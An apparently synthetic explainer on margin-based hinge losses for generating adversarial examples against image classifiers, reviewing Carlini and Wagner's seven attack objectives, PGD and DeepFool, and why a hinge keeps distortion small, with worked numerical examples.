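# Margin-based hinge losses for generating adversarial examples

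## What is a margin loss, and what is an attack trying to optimise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. The image network GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly, but after a faint pattern of noise was added, it labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

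Finding such a pattern is an optimisation problem. The attacker needs a function of the image, called a loss, whose slope shows which way to change each pixel. A margin-based hinge loss measures how far the correct class's score is above the highest score among the other classes, and it stops changing once one of those scores exceeds the correct class's by a set amount.

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks about ten years later, and researchers have usually tested attacks on images since.

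### Classifiers, scores and distances

An image enters the classifier as a list x of pixel intensities, each between 0 and 1. For every class i the network computes a raw score Z_i, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j)

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax keeps the logits in the same order. In the basic setting, called white-box, the attacker knows all the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much each output changes when each pixel changes.

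An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one that the attacker picks in advance. Carlini and Wagner gave the attack hinge its usual form in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They regard the untargeted attack as a substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. It takes less computation but is often less accurate.

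"Slightly" needs a measure too. The size of the change δ is the distortion, and three distances are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can rank the same changes to an image very differently. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel of a grey image by 0.5. The L0 distortion is 1, and the L2 and L∞ distortions are both 0.5. If the attacker raises 100 pixels by 0.05 each instead, L2 is still 0.5, but L0 rises to 100 and L∞ falls to 0.05. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

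### Two attack problems

Write y for the correct label and C(x) for the label that the classifier assigns. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

A fixed-budget attack looks for any error within a distortion limit ε:

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that C(x + δ) ≠ y

In both cases x + δ must remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen label. A common limit for small colour images is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

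Researchers score minimum-distortion attacks by their mean or median distortion, where smaller is better for the attacker. They often score fixed-budget attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The two problems are still closely related. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-distortion one by running it repeatedly. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success, then refines ε by binary search.

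Which problem matters more depends on the purpose. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change is a good measure of how sensitive a model is, but a poor representation of how an adversary behaves. Someone who wants to get past a filter, and may alter the input up to some limit, has good reason to use the whole allowance and make the error as confident as possible.

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With ℓ for the loss that the attacker wants to lower and α for the step size, its L∞ version takes three lines:

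1. Start at x′ = x, or at a random point within ε of x.
2. Step: x′ ← x′ − α · sign(∇ℓ(x′)).
3. Project: move x′ back to the nearest valid image within ε of x, then return to line 2.

Under L∞, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so line 2 uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. The projection then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this attack the common benchmark. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final loss values for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

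That conjecture took the loss as given. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD can make a model look far more robust than it is. They attributed this to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that Mądry and colleagues had used.

### Why the attacker cannot optimise the error itself

The obvious objective for an attack would be the classification error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the zero-one loss, which equals 1 if Z_y ≤ max_{i≠y} Z_i and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error.

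The zero-one loss gives PGD no useful gradient. If the model classifies an image correctly by some margin, a tiny change to any pixel leaves the label unchanged. The loss therefore stays at 0 and its gradient is 0, so line 2 of the algorithm doesn't change the image. The loss changes only at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the top score, and its gradient is undefined there because the loss jumps.

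Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss f, a function that changes gradually with the pixels and stands in for the error. Carlini and Wagner require f to be zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded. In a fixed-budget attack, PGD lowers f while keeping the perturbation δ within the limit. In a minimum-distortion attack, f can replace the condition on the label, which is hard to optimise directly. The attacker then minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where c sets the weight of f relative to the distortion.

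### The logit gap, the hinge and cross-entropy

The most direct surrogate is the logit gap m:

- untargeted: m = Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i
- targeted: m = max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t

The gap is positive when the attack has failed, zero at a tie, and negative when a wrong class (or, in a targeted attack, the target class) leads. Because softmax uses exponentials, an untargeted gap of 2 means that the model assigns the correct class e², or about 7.4, times the probability of the most probable wrong class.

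A margin loss is any attack loss built on m. The hinge loss adds a threshold:

max(m, −κ)

The attacker minimises the hinge loss. While m is above −κ, the loss equals m, so minimising it lowers the leading class's logit and raises the rival's. Once m falls below −κ, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. The confidence parameter κ therefore sets how far the attack pushes past the decision boundary, measured in logits, and at κ = 0 the push ends at the boundary.

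Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training classifiers, and many attacks reuse it. For the correct class it is

−log p_y = −Z_y + log Σ_j exp(Z_j)

Training lowers this quantity, and an untargeted attacker raises it. In the PGD scheme above, ℓ is then minus the cross-entropy.

The table shows the difference for a model with three classes. Class 1 is correct, and an attack changes the logits from the values in the first row to those in the last.

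| Logits | Gap m | Hinge, κ = 0 | Hinge, κ = 5 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| (3, 5, 1) | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2.14 |
| (1, 7, 1) | −6 | 0 | −5 | 6.00 |

At logits (6, 4, 1), the model classifies the input correctly, and both losses provide a gradient for the attack to follow. At (3, 5, 1), the attack has succeeded. The hinge loss with κ = 0 is at its minimum, so any further gradient comes from the distortion term, if the attack has one. Cross-entropy is 2.14 and has no upper bound, so the attack can nearly triple it by moving to (1, 7, 1), although the label was already wrong. With κ = 5, the hinge loss also keeps falling after misclassification, but only until the wrong class leads by five.

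Cross-entropy can also rank two candidate images in the wrong order. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example of this, which can be illustrated with ten classes. For image A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so it still classifies the image correctly. For image B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so it misclassifies the image. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attacker who maximises it will choose A, even though only B is an adversarial example. The logit gap ranks the two correctly, at about 0.10 for A and −0.04 for B.

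Robey and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the lowest value of m within the distortion limit is negative, the image that attains it is an adversarial example. If the lowest value is positive, no adversarial example exists within that limit. Minimising m is therefore the same problem as finding an adversarial example, whereas maximising cross-entropy is a different problem that often has a similar answer. However, the proof concerns the true minimum, which PGD may never reach because it takes local steps on a non-convex surface, so the theorem does not establish which loss works better in practice.

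The gap also can't replace a count of errors when comparing models. Suppose model P classifies all ten test images correctly after an attack, each with a gap of 0.1. Model Q gets nine of them wrong, each with a gap of −0.1, and one right with a gap of 10. The average gap is 0.1 for P and 0.91 for Q, so Q scores higher despite having a tenth of P's accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that only the zero-one loss, up to scaling and a constant for each label, always ranks models by their true robust error, so cross-entropy and margin losses can misrank them. Attackers can use a surrogate loss to search for adversarial examples, but they should report error counts.

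### Where the hinge came from

The hinge loss was used to train support vector machines, which are two-class classifiers, long before it was used in attacks. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended these machines to data that no boundary separates cleanly. Finding the boundary with the fewest training errors is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Cortes and Vapnik instead minimised the total amount by which training points fall short of a required margin. For a point with label s = ±1 and score g, the shortfall is max(0, 1 − s·g), which later authors named the hinge loss. *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines* (Crammer and Singer, 2001) generalised the margin to many classes without splitting the task into two-class problems.

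The attack hinge is nearly a mirror image of the support vector hinge, going flat once a point is wrong by κ rather than once it is right by a margin of 1. The two are also linked historically, because in 2013 Biggio, Roli and others attacked support vector machines and neural networks by gradient descent on the classifier's score. In Biggio and Roli's multiclass form, that attack maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score under a distance limit, which is a margin loss with no threshold.

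### Signs, and other things called a margin

Papers differ on the sign of the loss, but the algorithms are the same once the signs agree. From here on, m is positive when the attack has failed, and the attacker minimises it. Croce and Hein maximise −m, which they call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, and they leave out the threshold κ. Robey and colleagues also maximise −m and call it the "negative margin". Cinà and colleagues minimise, and they list the difference of logits, cross-entropy and a rescaled logit difference as the losses used in most current attacks.

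"Margin" can also mean a distance rather than the logit gap. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) uses it for the distance R from an image to the nearest point on the decision boundary, measured in the same units as the pixel values. A minimum-distortion attack tries to find this distance. The paper studies training methods that enlarge it, one of which adds the term max(0, γ − R) to the training loss. This term is also a hinge, but the defender uses it to adjust the network's weights until each image lies at least γ from the boundary, while an attacker uses the attack hinge to change the pixels with the weights fixed.

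To a first approximation, R is the logit gap divided by the size of the gap's gradient with respect to the pixels. A gap of 2 with a gradient of size 4 puts the boundary about 0.5 away, and the same gap with a gradient of size 40 puts it about 0.05 away. So a large gap alone does not make an image safe. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) shows that if the final layer's weight vectors are all equally far apart, the gap is proportional to the distance to the boundary in the space of features that feed that layer. That distance may differ from the distance in pixel space, where the attacker's distortion limit applies.

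## Which attack objective gave the smallest distortion when seven were compared?

A hinge loss on the logit gap gave the smallest distortion. Carlini and Wagner ran one minimum-distortion attack with seven different surrogate losses, first in 2016 and again for the 2017 revision of their paper. In the 2017 test, the hinge had the lowest average distortion of the four losses that succeeded on every image. Cross-entropy, which earlier papers had suggested most often, needed changes about 25% larger. However, a smooth logit loss with no flat region came within 2% of the hinge, so the hinge's flat region can explain little of its lead over cross-entropy.

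### Earlier attacks: L-BFGS and DeepFool

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted problem: find the smallest L2 change δ that makes the network assign a chosen label t. They could not solve it exactly, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

For a softmax classifier, the usual loss here is the cross-entropy of the target class. The optimiser was L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. Its box-constrained version keeps every pixel value within the valid range, so no separate step is needed to do this.

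The constant c multiplies the distortion here, so it works in the opposite direction to the penalty weight defined earlier. Increasing c keeps the image closer to the original but puts less weight on reaching the target label. An outer search tries different values of c. The closest adversarial image should come from the largest c that succeeds, although Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the search looks for the smallest. They also noted that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation.

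The attack still worked on every image tested. On one small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average root-mean-square change was 0.058 per pixel. Over 784 pixels, that is an L2 distance of about 1.6.

Two years later, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presented an attack with no penalty weight. For each wrong class, the attack makes a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary by dividing the score gap by the size of the gap's gradient. It then moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. A final 2% overshoot moves the image across the boundary.

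DeepFool moves toward the nearest boundary at each step, so it can't target a chosen label. On one MNIST network, it took 0.11 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 4. Its changes were also slightly smaller, averaging 20% of the image's L2 length compared with 25% for L-BFGS. But because each step is greedy, DeepFool isn't guaranteed to reach the boundary nearest the original image.

### The seven candidates

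Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty approach but moved the constant to the other term, minimising ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ). They then compared seven choices of f. The table lists the targeted versions, where p_t is the target's probability, P is the largest probability among the other classes, and m is the targeted logit gap. Softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of max(u, 0).

| Label | Built on | Shape | Formula |
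|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | probabilities | hinge | max(P − p_t, 0) |
| f4 | probabilities | hinge at one half | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) |
| f3 | probabilities | softplus | softplus(P − p_t) − log 2 |
| f1 | probabilities | logarithm (cross-entropy) | −log p_t, plus a constant |
| f5 | probabilities | logarithm | −log(2p_t) |
| f6 | logits | hinge | max(m, 0) |
| f7 | logits | softplus | softplus(m) − log 2 |

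The formulas for f1 and f5 are corrections, because the versions in the 2017 paper cannot be right. The paper gives f1 as minus the target's cross-entropy, plus 1. Minimising this would raise the cross-entropy and so lower the target's probability. The paper gives f5 as −log(2p_t − 2). A probability is never above 1, so the quantity inside the logarithm is never positive and the logarithm has no real value.

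The sign errors probably date from a revision in which the pair rewrote the list for a target class. In the 2016 version, the attack was untargeted and the formulas used p_y, the probability of the correct class. f1 was 1 minus the cross-entropy of the correct class, and f5 was −log(2 − 2p_y). Minimizing either one lowers p_y, as an untargeted attack should.

Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, acknowledged that two equations in the list were wrong, without saying which. He called the errors trivial and noted that the final attack used neither equation. He added that other objectives had worked better, "maybe because we got these wrong".

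Two of the candidates, f4 and f5, also require more than a successful attack, because they reach zero only when the target class has half the total probability. With ten classes, the target can be the most likely class with much less, such as 0.3 when no other class exceeds 0.2.

### How the comparison ran

Each objective also needed a way to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner tried three:

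- Projected gradient descent takes a step and then clips the image. The clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
- Clipped gradient descent leaves the stored values alone and clips only the copy that enters the network. A pixel far outside the range can then get stuck, since small changes to it have no effect.
- A change of variables writes each pixel as a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises the input to that function.

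Carlini and Wagner tested all 21 combinations of the seven objectives and three methods, each on 1,000 random instances. For every instance, they searched for the best penalty weight c in 20 steps of binary search. At each value of c they ran 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, for a total of 200,000 gradient steps per image under each combination. Plain gradient descent and momentum gave results of the same quality as Adam but took almost ten times as long.

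The 2017 version reports three cases. In the average case, the attacker picks the target at random from the wrong labels. In the best and worst cases, the attacker tries every wrong label and reports the easiest and the hardest, respectively. The published figures are for MNIST, but the objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

The next table shows mean L2 distortion and success rate with the change of variables. The 2017 column is the average case.

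| Objective | 2016, untargeted | 2017, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| f6, logit hinge | 1.11 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f7, logit softplus | 1.13 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) |
| f5, logarithm | 1.11 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) |
| f1, cross-entropy | 2.03 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) |
| f4, hinge at one half | 1.58 (73%) | 4.03 (55%) |
| f3, probability softplus | 1.33 (53%) | 3.47 (44%) |
| f2, probability hinge | 1.34 (78%) | 3.22 (44%) |

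In the 2017 comparison, the mean distortion was 3.22 for the probability hinge (f2) and 3.47 for the logit hinge, but these figures are not directly comparable because each covers only successful attacks. The probability hinge failed on 56% of the instances, probably the harder ones, which the logit hinge's average includes. A fair comparison would use the same images for both.

How much worse cross-entropy does than the logit hinge also depends on how the attack handles the pixel limits. In the 2016 test, cross-entropy needed 83% more distortion when both used the change of variables, 47% more with clipped descent and 38% more with projected descent.

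### Does the explanation hold?

Carlini and Wagner gave two explanations. Their 2016 explanation was that cross-entropy has no upper bound, so an untargeted attack finds strong adversarial examples that are far from the original.

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 explanation concerns the penalty weight c. Since c is fixed during each run, the gradient of c · f should stay roughly in balance with the gradient of the distortion term. They argued that f1 and f4 make this impossible. Near the original image, the gradient of f4 is tiny, so the attack moves only if c is enormous. As the target's probability rises, the gradient grows exponentially, and with such a large c, the f4 term overwhelms the distortion term. When they let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f4 was 10⁶. They worked through the argument for f4 and wrote that the one for f1 is similar.

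We can test this by differentiating the objectives. In a two-class classifier that gives the target class probability p, p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as the target's logit rises and the other logit stays fixed. The table shows the size of each objective's derivative with respect to the target logit, from a confident correct classification on the left to a confident error on the right.

| Objective | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.01 | p just below 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
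|---|---|---|---|---|
| f4, hinge at one half | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f2, probability hinge | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f3, probability softplus | 0.0000015 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| f1, f5 and f7 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| f6, logit hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explanation fits f4 well, because its derivative grows about 250,000-fold between the starting image and the boundary, and no fixed c can suit both. The same is true of f2 and f3, which Carlini and Wagner did not name in this argument. These three are the only objectives with this problem and the only ones that failed on some images.

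Targeted cross-entropy doesn't fit this explanation, because its gradient doesn't grow exponentially and c doesn't need to be enormous. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. This is close to 1 at the start, one half at the boundary, and small only after the attack has succeeded. When the model is confident in the correct class, the gradient is almost identical to that of the logit hinge, because both raise the target's logit and lower the correct class's logit with a weight of about 1.

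Carlini and Wagner report that the average gradient of f1 is 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. Ordinary targeted cross-entropy would not produce such a small gradient near the original image on a confident model. Either the label "f1" is a mistake for f4, or the f1 they ran was a different function from ordinary targeted cross-entropy.

The argument fits the untargeted test of 2016 much better. In that test, f1 amounts to log p_y, and its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is 1 − p_y. This derivative is tiny while the model is confident and correct, and approaches 1 after the attack has succeeded, which is the worst order for keeping the change small. The untargeted f5 has the derivative p_y, which starts near 1 and falls after the attack succeeds. It tied with the logit hinge at a distortion of 1.11, while cross-entropy gave 2.03.

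In the 2017 test, the two logarithmic objectives, f1 and f5, should have tied. The repaired f5, −log(2p_t), differs from f1, −log p_t, only by the constant log 2, which doesn't affect the gradient. Yet f5 had an average distortion of 3.58, and f1 had 4.35. A different repair, log(2 − 2p_t), would make the two objectives distinct, but its derivative is tiny at the start, so it would probably have failed as often as f4. The code used for the two objectives must have differed in some way that isn't shown in the formulas.

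The 25% figure is therefore a weak estimate of how much targeted cross-entropy increases distortion. If f5 really was −log(2p_t), its row is a second measurement of the same loss, and it shows an increase of about 3%.

### How much the flat region contributed

The logit softplus, f7, is the most informative comparison for the hinge. Both use the same logit gap, but f7's slope never reaches zero. When the target's logit leads by 2, the slope is 0.12, so the attack can still lower the loss by moving further from the original.

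In 2017, f7 had an average distortion of 3.53, 1.7% more than the hinge's 3.47. In 2016, with the change of variables, f7 averaged 1.13 and the hinge 1.11. Both had a standard deviation of 0.38, so with 1,000 independent instances per objective, chance would produce a gap of about 0.02. With projected descent, f7 did better than the hinge, averaging 1.14 against 1.27.

In these averages, the flat region accounted for at most about 2% of the distortion, and perhaps none. The successful objectives all have a gradient of useful size at the starting image, which an attacker can get from logits or from a suitable logarithm of a probability. This result comes from an experiment that tuned c separately for every image, which took a lot of computation. The hinge also works with many values of c, but a 20-step search would mostly hide that advantage.

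The ranking also does not hold for every attack. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) compared cross-entropy with two margin losses in an attack that may change only a limited number of pixels. Cross-entropy had the lowest success rate on CIFAR-10 but the highest on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On both datasets, the margin losses tended to produce changes that were harder to see. This difference in visibility is consistent with the 2016–2017 results, which compared distortion rather than success within a pixel limit.

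### The finished L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner built their attack on the logit hinge, with a threshold κ that they set to 0 in the main experiments. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(m(x′), −κ)

where x′ is the altered image. The distortion term is the squared L2 distance. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, implemented the attack as follows:

1. Write each pixel as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), and choose the starting w that reproduces the original image.
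2. Set c to 0.001.
3. Adjust w with 10,000 steps of Adam to lower the objective.
4. After each step, check whether x′ has the target label. If it does, and it is closer to the original than any earlier success, store it.
5. Change c. If no value has succeeded yet, multiply it by ten. Otherwise, move it to the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
6. Return w and Adam to their starting state and go back to line 3. After nine rounds, return the stored image.

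The function tanh maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can change w freely. However, the substitution slows changes to pixels near black or white, because a small change in w moves a pixel at the rate 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. Adam partly compensates by scaling up the step for variables with small gradients. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the code first shrinks the image's range slightly.

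Storing the best image at every step (line 4) also matters, because the attack then doesn't depend on where Adam finishes. If a run crosses the boundary and then drifts too far, the attack can still use that run's closest successful image.

Carlini and Wagner also restart the search from random points around the original image, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far. This reduced distortion by 12% on average in the 2016 tests. Rounding to whole brightness levels can undo the attack when the changes are very small, so they search nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time.

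They extended the method to the L0 and L∞ distances. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly and after each run freezes the pixel whose change did least to lower the loss. For L∞, it replaces the distance with a penalty on every pixel change above a limit τ, because penalising only the largest change had made the optimiser alternate between two pixels. It lowers τ by 10% after each round in which all the changes are below τ.

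### How small the changes were

The 2017 paper compares the L2 attack with its own implementation of DeepFool on 1,000 images from each dataset. Both attacks succeeded on every image. The figures are mean L2 distances.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L2 attack, easiest target (untargeted on ImageNet) | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 attack, random target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
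| L2 attack, hardest target (least likely class on ImageNet) | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

DeepFool's changes were 1.6 times as large as the L2 attack's on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack could reach the hardest of the nine wrong labels with less distortion than DeepFool needed to reach any wrong label at all.

The loss does not fully explain this result. DeepFool also uses differences between class scores and stops just past the decision boundary. The two attacks differ mainly in how they search. DeepFool takes a few greedy steps, while the L2 attack takes thousands of steps to balance distortion against the logit gap, and in the easiest-target case it repeats the whole process for each wrong label. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

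The comparison with L-BFGS also needs care, because the attacks differ in their optimiser and their handling of pixel limits as well as their loss. In the 2016 version, with random targets, the L2 attack's average distortion was 1.51 on MNIST, against 3.24 for L-BFGS, and 0.31 on CIFAR-10, against 3.13. L-BFGS also failed on 17% of the CIFAR-10 images. The tenfold gap on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the 83% gap between cross-entropy and the hinge when everything else was equal. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls the margin loss the only difference between the two formulations, which fairly describes the objectives but leaves out the other differences between the attacks.

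In the 2017 paper, the logit hinge gives an average distortion of 3.47 on MNIST in the seven-way comparison, but the finished attack, which uses the same loss, averages 1.76 with random targets. Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference, and the 12% improvement from random restarts is too small to account for it. The seven-way figures are therefore more reliable for ranking the objectives than for estimating how far an MNIST image lies from the decision boundary.

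The attack soon became a standard, and it also broke defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier attacks. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) still described it as the most effective white-box attack for L2 distortion. Their method reached comparable distortion in as few as 100 iterations, whereas the nine rounds in Carlini's code total 90,000. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) suggested holding c constant to save time.

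Carlini later judged the attack too complicated. He recalled that Adam, the long binary search and the tanh substitution had each improved the results by about 5%, but the resulting method was slow and hard to understand. He thought plain gradient descent would have been good enough, and he preferred PGD for its simplicity. Later attacks have not ended the search for the smallest distortion. When Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations in 815 experiments, none achieved a perfect score for optimality.

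## Why does a loss that stops at a threshold keep the distortion small?

Once the logit gap passes the threshold, the hinge is flat, and the distortion term is the only part of the objective that still has a gradient. The attack then directly minimises the distance to the original image, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* points out. If the image has moved too far, the next steps move it back towards the original. A loss that keeps falling after the label has changed keeps pushing the image away from the original, and the more weight it has, the further away the attack settles.

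In a simple model, the hinge gives the same distortion for every penalty weight c above a certain value. On real networks, the distortion depends on c, so attacks that use the hinge still have to search for a good value of c.

### The hinge as an exact penalty

At κ = 0, the attacker wants to minimise ‖δ‖² subject to m ≤ 0. The L2 attack applies a penalty method to this problem. It minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where the second term replaces the constraint and grows with the violation.

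*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual routine, in which the attacker picks a weight for the loss by rule of thumb, minimises the sum of the distortion and the weighted loss, and repeats with larger weights until the solution satisfies the constraint. With many penalties, the solution only approaches the correct one as the weight grows without limit. The hinge is an exact penalty, so a finite weight is enough to give the correct solution.

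A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the gap falls steadily as the image moves away from the original, so that m = 4 − 2t, where t is the L2 distortion. The decision boundary is at t = 2, which is therefore the smallest distortion that any attack can achieve. With the hinge, the sum is

t² + c · max(4 − 2t, 0)

The slope of the sum is 2t − 2c before the boundary at t = 2 and 2t after it. At c = 1 the minimum is at t = 1, where the gap is still 2, so the attack fails. For any c of 2 or more, the sum falls until t = 2 and rises after that, so raising c further does not move the minimum.

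For comparison, the softplus loss, log(1 + exp(m)), is the cross-entropy of the target class in a two-class model. With this loss, t² + c · log(1 + exp(4 − 2t)) is smallest where t = c / (1 + exp(2t − 4)), and this value of t increases with c. The table also includes the squared hinge, max(m, 0)², a common penalty in general optimisation.

| c | Hinge | Softplus | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
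| 1 | 1.00 (fails) | 0.90 (fails) | 1.60 (fails) |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.48 (fails) | 1.78 (fails) |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.88 (fails) |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.54 | 1.95 (fails) |
| 100 | 2.00 | 3.64 | 1.995 (fails) |

The hinge can keep the minimum at the boundary because it has a corner there, where its slope jumps from its full value to zero. The minimum stays at that corner as long as the full slope is steeper than the distortion term's. A flat region beyond the boundary is not enough without the corner. The squared hinge has the flat region too, but its slope shrinks to zero as the gap closes. Close to the boundary, that slope is always weaker than the distortion term's, so the minimum falls short of the boundary at every c.

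This condition gives the smallest weight that works. If R is the distance to the boundary and ‖∇m‖ is the size of the gap's gradient there, the attacker needs c · ‖∇m‖ ≥ 2R, or

c ≥ 2R / ‖∇m‖

In the example, this is 2 × 2 / 2 = 2. It is also the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, the rate at which the squared distortion rises as the attacker requires a larger lead for the wrong class.

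In this example, an attacker who searches over c will find c = 4 for the softplus loss, which gives a distortion of 2, the same as with the hinge. The hinge's advantage here is that the distortion is less sensitive to c. To stay within 5% of the best distortion, the softplus attacker must choose c between 4 and about 4.7, while the hinge attacker can choose any value from 2 upwards. This fits the comparison of seven objectives, where a 20-step search for c left the two losses within 2% of each other.

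An untargeted attack that raises the correct class's cross-entropy has a more serious problem. In the two-class example, it minimizes t² − c · log(1 + exp(2t − 4)), and no value of c puts the minimum at the boundary, t = 2. At c = 4 there are two equally low minima, at about t = 0.09 and t = 3.91, with a peak between them at the boundary. With a smaller c, the lower minimum is on the side where the attack fails, and with a larger c it is close to t = c, about twice as far out as necessary or more. Cross-entropy's poor result in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 untargeted test is consistent with this. Its excess distortion was smaller there than in the example, probably because their attack keeps the closest successful example it finds during the search.

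### Choosing c on real networks

The assumption of a linear gap is plausible. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each original image to its adversarial example and recorded the target's logit. On the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

The distortion still depended on c. In a test on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the hinge attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the mean distortion rose with c, whereas the linear example predicts no change.

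Carlini and Wagner attribute the larger distortion at large c to greedy early steps. The squared distortion has zero gradient at the original image, so the first step follows the loss alone. With a moderate c, the distortion term soon affects the direction. With c = 100 and the example's slope of 2, the loss term's gradient has magnitude 200, while the distortion term's gradient is at most 4 before the boundary. The image therefore moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which on a curved surface may not lead to the nearest point of the boundary. The example can't show this effect because in one dimension there is only one route to the boundary.

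After the image crosses the decision boundary, the distortion term should in principle move it along the boundary to a point closer to the original, but the optimisation may stop at a local minimum first or run out of steps. Adam probably makes this worse. It divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a few huge gradients from the loss shrink the steps that follow, including those that would reduce the distortion.

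The remedy is to use the smallest c that succeeds, which makes the optimiser reduce both terms together instead of one after the other. Carlini and Wagner compared this rule with the best c for each image. The rule's distortion was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%, which is good enough for a search rule.

The best c also differs greatly from image to image. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST for their 2018 paper, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, or about 0.0005 to 32. The formula above suggests why. If two images both have a gap of 2 but their gradients have sizes 4 and 40, the smallest values of c that work are 0.25 and 0.0025, so a tenfold difference in gradient size produces a hundredfold difference in c.

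Rony and colleagues also found that networks trained on adversarial examples often need a larger c. The formula predicts this if such training makes the gap less steep and the boundary farther away.

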